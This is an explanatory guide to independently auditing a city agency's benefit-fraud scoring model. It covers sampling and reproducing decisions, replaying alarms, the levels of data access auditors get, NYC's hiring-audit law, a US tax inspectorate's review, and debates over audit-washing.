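### Fixing the question and getting the files

The reviewer might ask, "From January to June, did the system handle at most 13% of applications wrongly and needlessly investigate at most 27% of the platform workers who applied, and did staff act on every alarm?" The reviewer and the agency sign this question before anyone calculates the results, so that neither can change the limits to suit them.

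NAO's *How to audit artificial intelligence models* warns that developers often focus on improving one numerical measure and neglect legality, transparency and fairness. The managers who own the system may also never tell the developers what they need from it. The reviewer can check for this by asking the head of benefits and the lead developer separately what the model is for. If one answers "fewer needless investigations" and the other "more errors found", the agency has no agreed standard.

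A review can also miss a system that nobody has listed. The IRS, the American tax authority, listed 10 uses of AI in August 2022 and 126 in June 2025, but GAO, the auditor that works for Congress, found that the longer list was still incomplete. The city agency's reviewer should compare the agency's list with its software contracts and payments.

*Auditing AI*, an essay on access, argues that auditors should base their demands on the purpose of the audit. The agency's reviewer can therefore note beside each requested item which step it is for. For example, reconstructing a decision requires the original inputs and the software version, and tracing an alarm requires emails and meeting notes. To protect applicants, the reviewer can read personal files on the agency's own computers and take away only results.

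### Rebuilding decisions and figures

The reviewer draws 300 applications at random from the front office's list of everything it received, because the decision log would omit any application that never reached it. The reviewer then reruns each application through the version of the software that handled it. If all 300 scores match the originals, the reviewer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the agency's scores cannot be reproduced.

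A matching score does not show what staff did with it. *AI Auditing* (2024), a checklist from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), covers the whole process because a very accurate model can still work badly or do harm in use. The reviewer should therefore follow some of the 300 cases from the form to the payment and ask the employees involved why they investigated or dropped them.

Recomputing the agency's figures can expose errors that look harmless in a summary. In *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, a summary of the five-country white paper, Beckstrom explains that a model's results look too good if developers test it on the data they used to build it. Suppose the agency reports 180 errors in 2,000 test files, a rate of 9%, and the reviewer finds that 800 of those files were also in the training data. If the system got 32 of those 800 wrong (4%), the other 148 errors were among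 the 1,200 new files, a rate of about 12%.

The reviewer should also test the outcome labels. If a second investigator re-examines 100 closed cases without seeing the first findings and reaches a different finding in eight, a reported error rate of 10% means little, because the labels may be wrong almost as often as the model.

For the sensitivity test, the reviewer applies error rates from recent random checks to the agency's operating range. Before launch, the worst mix of applicants that the range allows had an estimated error rate of 12.2%. If the error rate for platform workers has since risen from 30% to 36%, the same mix gives 13.3%. The range would then be out of date, even if every month's mix has so far stayed within it.

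### Replaying a fault and following old alarms

The reviewer tests the agency's alarms by copying a past month of data into a test version of the monitoring software and damaging the copy. For example, the reviewer makes 11% of requests to the payroll register fail, starting at a random time that the monitoring team does not know. The software should stop scoring the affected files within two batches of 200 requests, a little over a day's applications. The reviewer also replays the undamaged month, since an alarm that always sounds would pass the first test.

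The alarm on the error rate is harder to replay accurately because it depends on outcome labels, which arrive later. If the replay fed in each outcome on the day of the application, the alarm would seem three months faster than it is, so the reviewer has to feed in each outcome on the date when staff established it.

An alarm helps only if someone responds to it, so the reviewer asks who received each one, what they decided and whether they reopened the affected cases. If the log shows 14 alarms in a year, and staff closed three with the words "no action" and never opened two others, that is a management failure that a better detector wouldn't fix. The reviewer also checks whether anyone changed the limits. If the tolerance for needless investigations of platform workers went from three points to five in the week after their rate reached 28%, somebody must be able to justify the change.

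The reviewer should also work backwards from successful appeals and known faults, checking whether each one triggered an alarm.

### Hearing people, publishing and returning

The reviewer randomly selects 40 applicants the model flagged, including some who withdrew, and pays them for an interview. Volunteers would mostly be people with a complaint or time to spare. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, includes surveys and interviews among its six methods for auditing online platforms. Surveys and interviews give only a rough picture of what goes wrong, but the reviewer can use them to decide what to test next. If five of the 40 say that investigators contacted their employers, the reviewer can check the log to see how often that happened.

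Before publication, the agency may correct factual errors but not change the conclusions. The report should name the model version and the dates, since a later update can make the results out of date. It should also list anything the reviewer asked for and didn't get.

Six months later, the reviewer repeats the tests that failed, because a reply from management isn't enough. In New York City, for example, a state comptroller's audit found that the city had no effective framework for governing AI, according to the local news outlet City & State (2023). When the comptroller examined the subject again, the city was relying on its agencies to report which AI tools they used (City & State, 2026). A city spokesperson pointed out that the latest yearly list contained a record number of tools, but that list could still be incomplete.

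### What access changes

Reviewers often get much less than these steps require. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, simulated audits to measure how much that matters. One model predicted whether people on parole in the US state of Georgia would reoffend within three years. The other predicted which low-income New Yorkers had public health insurance. The auditor's task was to measure the gap between racial groups with three levels of access:

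1. Totals only, meaning the numbers of right and wrong predictions for each group.
2. Individual records with the model's outputs, or with the chance to run the model on them.
3. Individual records without the outputs, so that the auditor has to train a copy of the model from a description.

The researchers calculated each gap from complete data, with a 95% interval. They then made the data worse and counted how many of the new estimates fell inside that interval. They did this for the models' real gaps, which were fairly small, and for large gaps they created artificially.

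Totals worked well, and an organisation can protect the individuals in them with *differential privacy*, which adds random noise to each count. A smaller value of the setting ε means more noise. The noise changes a count by one on average at ε = 1 and by 20 at ε = 0.05, which would matter for a count as small as the city agency's 60 needless investigations of pensioners. With all the records and ε = 1, every estimate in the simulations fell inside the interval. With only 1,000 records and a large gap, the share dropped to 20% in the insurance case and 52% in the parole case, though errors of this size would rarely have changed an auditor's conclusion. The paper gives identical figures for 1,000 and 5,000 records when the gap was small, so some of those figures were probably copied by mistake.

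With individual records, the damage depended on what was missing. The ranges cover both models and both sizes of gap:

| What the auditor received | Estimates inside the interval, with outputs | Without outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of the records | 64% to 72% | 65% to 70% |
| 3% of the records | 18% to 24% | 19% to 26% |
| All records, but one input missing | 12% to 93% | Under 1% to 66% |
| All records, but 1% of key values missing for the disadvantaged group | 49% to 95% | Under 1% to 65% |
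| Synthetic records | 7% at most | 8% at most |

An estimate outside the interval can still show correctly which group the model is biased against, but small samples sometimes showed the wrong group. When the true gap was seven percentage points, this happened in over 10% of the samples of 1,000 records and 25% of those of 500. Ordinary sampling error would explain only about 1% and 5%. The rest probably comes from how the researchers repeatedly retrained the model and resampled the data.

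Synthetic records, which are artificial records that imitate the patterns in real data, did worst because they smoothed away the gaps between groups. Data from one generator showed equal treatment whether or not the groups were actually treated equally. An agency that offers synthetic records to protect privacy may be giving a reviewer data that can't reveal discrimination.

Missing inputs are a problem only when the auditor has to run a model on the incomplete records. If the file already contains the original outputs, the rates for each group stay correct, so the city agency's reviewer should insist on getting them. Without them, the auditor of the parole model would have needed about 160% more data to get reliable estimates, because training a copy of the model uses up most of the records.

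The simulations made the auditor's task easier by always providing everyone's race and true outcome. They also tested each defect separately, whereas a real file may have several at once.

Totals can still be powerful evidence. According to Zaccour and colleagues, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had only totals in 2021 when it examined a tax authority algorithm for detecting childcare benefit fraud. Its analysis later served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government. But whoever supplies totals decides which groups they describe. If the city agency reports one figure for all platform workers, the reviewer can't find out whether couriers fare worse than taxi drivers or reconstruct any individual decision.

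In their research summary *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) favour letting auditors analyse complete records in a secure environment. Lighthouse Reports had more limited access in Amsterdam, where the city ran the journalists' tests for them.

### Testing from outside

A reviewer with no inside access can still send test cases to a system and observe the results. If 100 pairs of invented applications differ only in the type of work, any consistent difference in which ones are flagged comes from that entry. The agency can't prepare the files in advance or withhold an embarrassing result, and the test covers the system that applicants face. Other outside reviewers use public records or build a copy of the system. In 2023 the French group La Quadrature du Net had neither the family benefits agency's records nor a way to query its fraud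 model, so it rebuilt the model and tested the copy on invented typical households.

Testing with invented applicants has serious limits. They have no true outcome, so the test can't measure errors. Changing one entry also misses the combined effect of other details that tend to go with it, such as irregular earnings. With 100 applications from each of two groups and about 20% flagged, the margin of error on the difference in flag rates is 11 percentage points if the files aren't matched in pairs. Submitting false benefit claims may also be a crime, so the reviewer needs permission or a test version of the system, which makes the test less of a surprise.

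Outside reviewers are also easy to attack. When ProPublica analysed COMPAS, an American tool that predicts reoffending, in 2016, the tool's supplier and academics objected to ProPublica's methods. Zaccour and colleagues blame such disputes largely on poor access. AlgorithmWatch, a German group, stopped an investigation of Instagram under pressure from the platform's owner, Meta.

Zaccour and colleagues argue that when outsiders find a worrying gap between groups, it should be taken seriously even if the data are imperfect, because incomplete data more often hide gaps than exaggerate them. Such a gap is a sound reason to open an inquiry, but it doesn't prove bias, because in their simulations a model that treated groups equally could look biased when values were missing mainly for one group.

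### Who should carry out the review

| Reviewer | Independence | Access | Skill | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal auditors | Weak, since the agency employs them | Nearly complete | Know the procedures, may lack data scientists | Can go to the board |
| Paid outside firm | Depends on who chooses and pays it | Whatever the contract grants | Often strong in testing, weaker on benefits | None beyond the contract |
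| Public inspectorate | Strong | Usually a legal right to records | Strong in auditing, varies in computing | Can demand records, but often only recommend changes |
| Researchers and journalists | Strong, though they need funding and publishable findings | Public records and voluntary help | Often strong, but uneven | Publicity and court cases |

Internal auditors can see problems early, as HMRC's did with Child Benefit, but they need a committee that asks them about problems. Digital Watch's *UK NAO guide sets AI oversight questions for public bodies* describes a guide with questions for such committees to put to managers, starting with why the organisation is using AI.

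A paid firm has a conflict of interest if the agency can replace it with a milder one next year, or if it also sells the agency advice or software. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) treats independence and professional standing as conditions for trust in any audit, which auditors have to establish over time with regulators and others. Financial auditors have had generations to do this. Groves (2024) writes in *Code & conduct* that the AI industry has no professional body or certification scheme for auditors, and that people don't agree on what makes an auditor independent.

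Public inspectorates have the best combination of independence and access. They have also started to work together. SAI Israel (2026), the Israeli audit office, announced the results of a joint audit by 12 national offices of how well governments are prepared for AI. Inspectorates usually struggle with a lack of skill, though the guidance differs on how much they need. Beckstrom says that auditing an AI project has much in common with auditing any other project and doesn't always require specialists. The NAO says auditors need to understand common programming languages and be able to use suitable software. Both are right, but about different steps. An experienced auditor without specialist skills can trace alarms, but reconstructing a score requires someone who can run the code.

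The best arrangement for the city agency would be a review led by the city's public auditor, who would hire a technical firm for the steps that need one. The council would pay the firm, appoint it for a fixed number of years and bar it from selling anything else to the agency.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City was the first place to require independent bias audits of commercial machine learning systems. Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, applies to automated tools for hiring and promotion. An employer that uses one must commission an independent audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates.

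The auditor calculates an *impact ratio*, which is the percentage of a group that the tool selects divided by the percentage it selects from the most-selected group. If a tool selects 50% of white candidates and 35% of Black candidates, the ratio for Black candidates is 0.70. In American practice, a ratio below 0.80 is considered a warning, but the law allows the employer to publish the 0.70 and keep using the tool.

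The ratio can also hide large differences when most people pass. The city agency's model leaves 96% of pensioners and 86% of the self-employed unflagged, a comfortable ratio of 0.90, but it flags the self-employed three and a half times as often as pensioners.

Groves reports on interviews that the Ada Lovelace Institute and Data & Society, an American research group, held with auditors and other experts from June 2023 to January 2024. The researchers could find only around 20 employers in New York City that had completed and published an audit. The city's AI hiring law applies only if a tool "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that this means the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than anything else or uses it to overrule a person. An employer that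 gives the tool's score and an interview equal weight can decide that the law doesn't apply. Because of this, one can't tell from the small number of audits how many employers broke the law and how many were outside it.

Groves found that the law had some benefits. It created a standard test, and auditors said it had led some companies to adopt wider safeguards. One interviewee described the law as a poor first attempt that would make later ones better. But auditors struggled to get the data they needed.

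Enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported on the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. DLA Piper, a law firm that advises employers, summarises the findings. The department had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The auditors also phoned the city's information line with complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department had its own enforcement workbook and a city technology office to consult, but used neither. It agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

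The comptroller's method is worth copying. The auditors repeated the department's work on the same 32 audits, so they could compare results directly, and the calls tested the complaint system as an ordinary person would use it.

Other rules cover different systems. Amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in effect since January 2026, require employers to give notice about AI and forbid them to use it in a discriminatory way in employment decisions (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). The EU's Digital Services Act requires independent audits at least once a year, but only of very large online platforms and search engines. None of these laws would make the city agency commission an audit of its benefit model.

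### The US tax inspectorate's review

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the IRS, had legal powers and inside access that New York's private auditors lacked. In 2026 it reviewed five high-impact uses of AI that help the IRS decide which cases to work on. According to ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, two had no documented impact assessment, and the IRS had assessed the other three under guidance that predated memorandum M-25-21, the current federal rules. Four of the five had no records of data-quality tests.

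IRS staff told the inspectors that they had checked the data and found them fit for use. They may have, but without records nobody else can tell what they checked or repeat it. The lack of documented tests is more worrying because the data came from a warehouse that, according to its own web page, should not be relied on in place of the original systems for operational decisions. Five cases from an inventory of 225 are too few to show how common the problem is at the IRS.

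M-25-21 gave agencies until April 2026 to adopt its minimum practices or stop using the systems. For systems already in use, the IRS agreed to complete the assessments by November 2026, seven months after the deadline. It also introduced standard data-quality checks in July. Its managers said the Treasury had still not sent them guidance on applying the memorandum.

TIGTA had already called for faster progress in *Governance Efforts Should Be Accelerated To Ensure the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024). It has reviewed results as well as paperwork. The tax blog Don't Mess With Taxes reports TIGTA's finding that the IRS's selection models led to many examinations that ended with no change in tax, the equivalent of the city agency's needless investigations. TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* recommends using examination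 results to monitor these models. In its next review, TIGTA should ask for the finished assessments and then repeat some of the data tests itself.

### Whether audits whitewash bad systems

The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* argues that a poor audit can be worse than none, because it gives false assurance and may excuse the harm it was supposed to prevent. The city agency could mislead applicants without lying if it hired a firm to check only that the software calculates scores correctly, then announced that its model had passed an independent audit. Applicants would reasonably take this to mean that the model is fair. Zaccour and colleagues see a similar danger in organisations that take credit for openness when they release poor data that conceal gaps.

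Defenders of auditing reply that the remedy is a better audit. The German Marshall Fund itself wants clear answers about who conducts an audit, on what terms and with what scope. DRCF's *Algorithmic audit*, by a forum of British regulators, suggests that regulators could accredit auditors, ensure they get access and act when an audit finds harm. Local Law 144 supports the critics on one point, because it required employers to publish audit results but not to fix the problems found. It is weak evidence against auditing in general, because the comptroller and TIGTA, who had better access and a public duty to report, found failures that the organisations they reviewed hadn't disclosed.

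An audit deserves little trust if nobody can say whether the agency could have failed it and what would have happened if it had.

### Whether a review must question the purpose

Other critics say that testing a system for errors and gaps accepts that the system should exist. When the Dutch government refused to allow a technical audit of SyRI, a system it used to combine data and detect fraud, several organisations took the government to court instead. A court in The Hague agreed with them that SyRI breached European law (*Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*), an objection that a lower error rate would not have answered.

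The argument against having reviewers judge whether a programme is desirable is that auditors have no mandate to make policy. A reviewer who declares a lawful programme undesirable may lose the access and trust that the rest of the review depends on, and elected politicians can ignore the opinion anyway. Audit offices do ask about purpose in a limited way. For example, Beckstrom's first question for an agency is whether it has a clear goal.

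The city agency's reviewer can also report on alternatives to a new version of the model. If a trial shows that a clearer application form would prevent 200 of the 600 errors a month, the council should know that before it pays for another version. The reviewer can report the costs of the form and the new version, and who would bear them, and leave the council to decide whether to keep the model.
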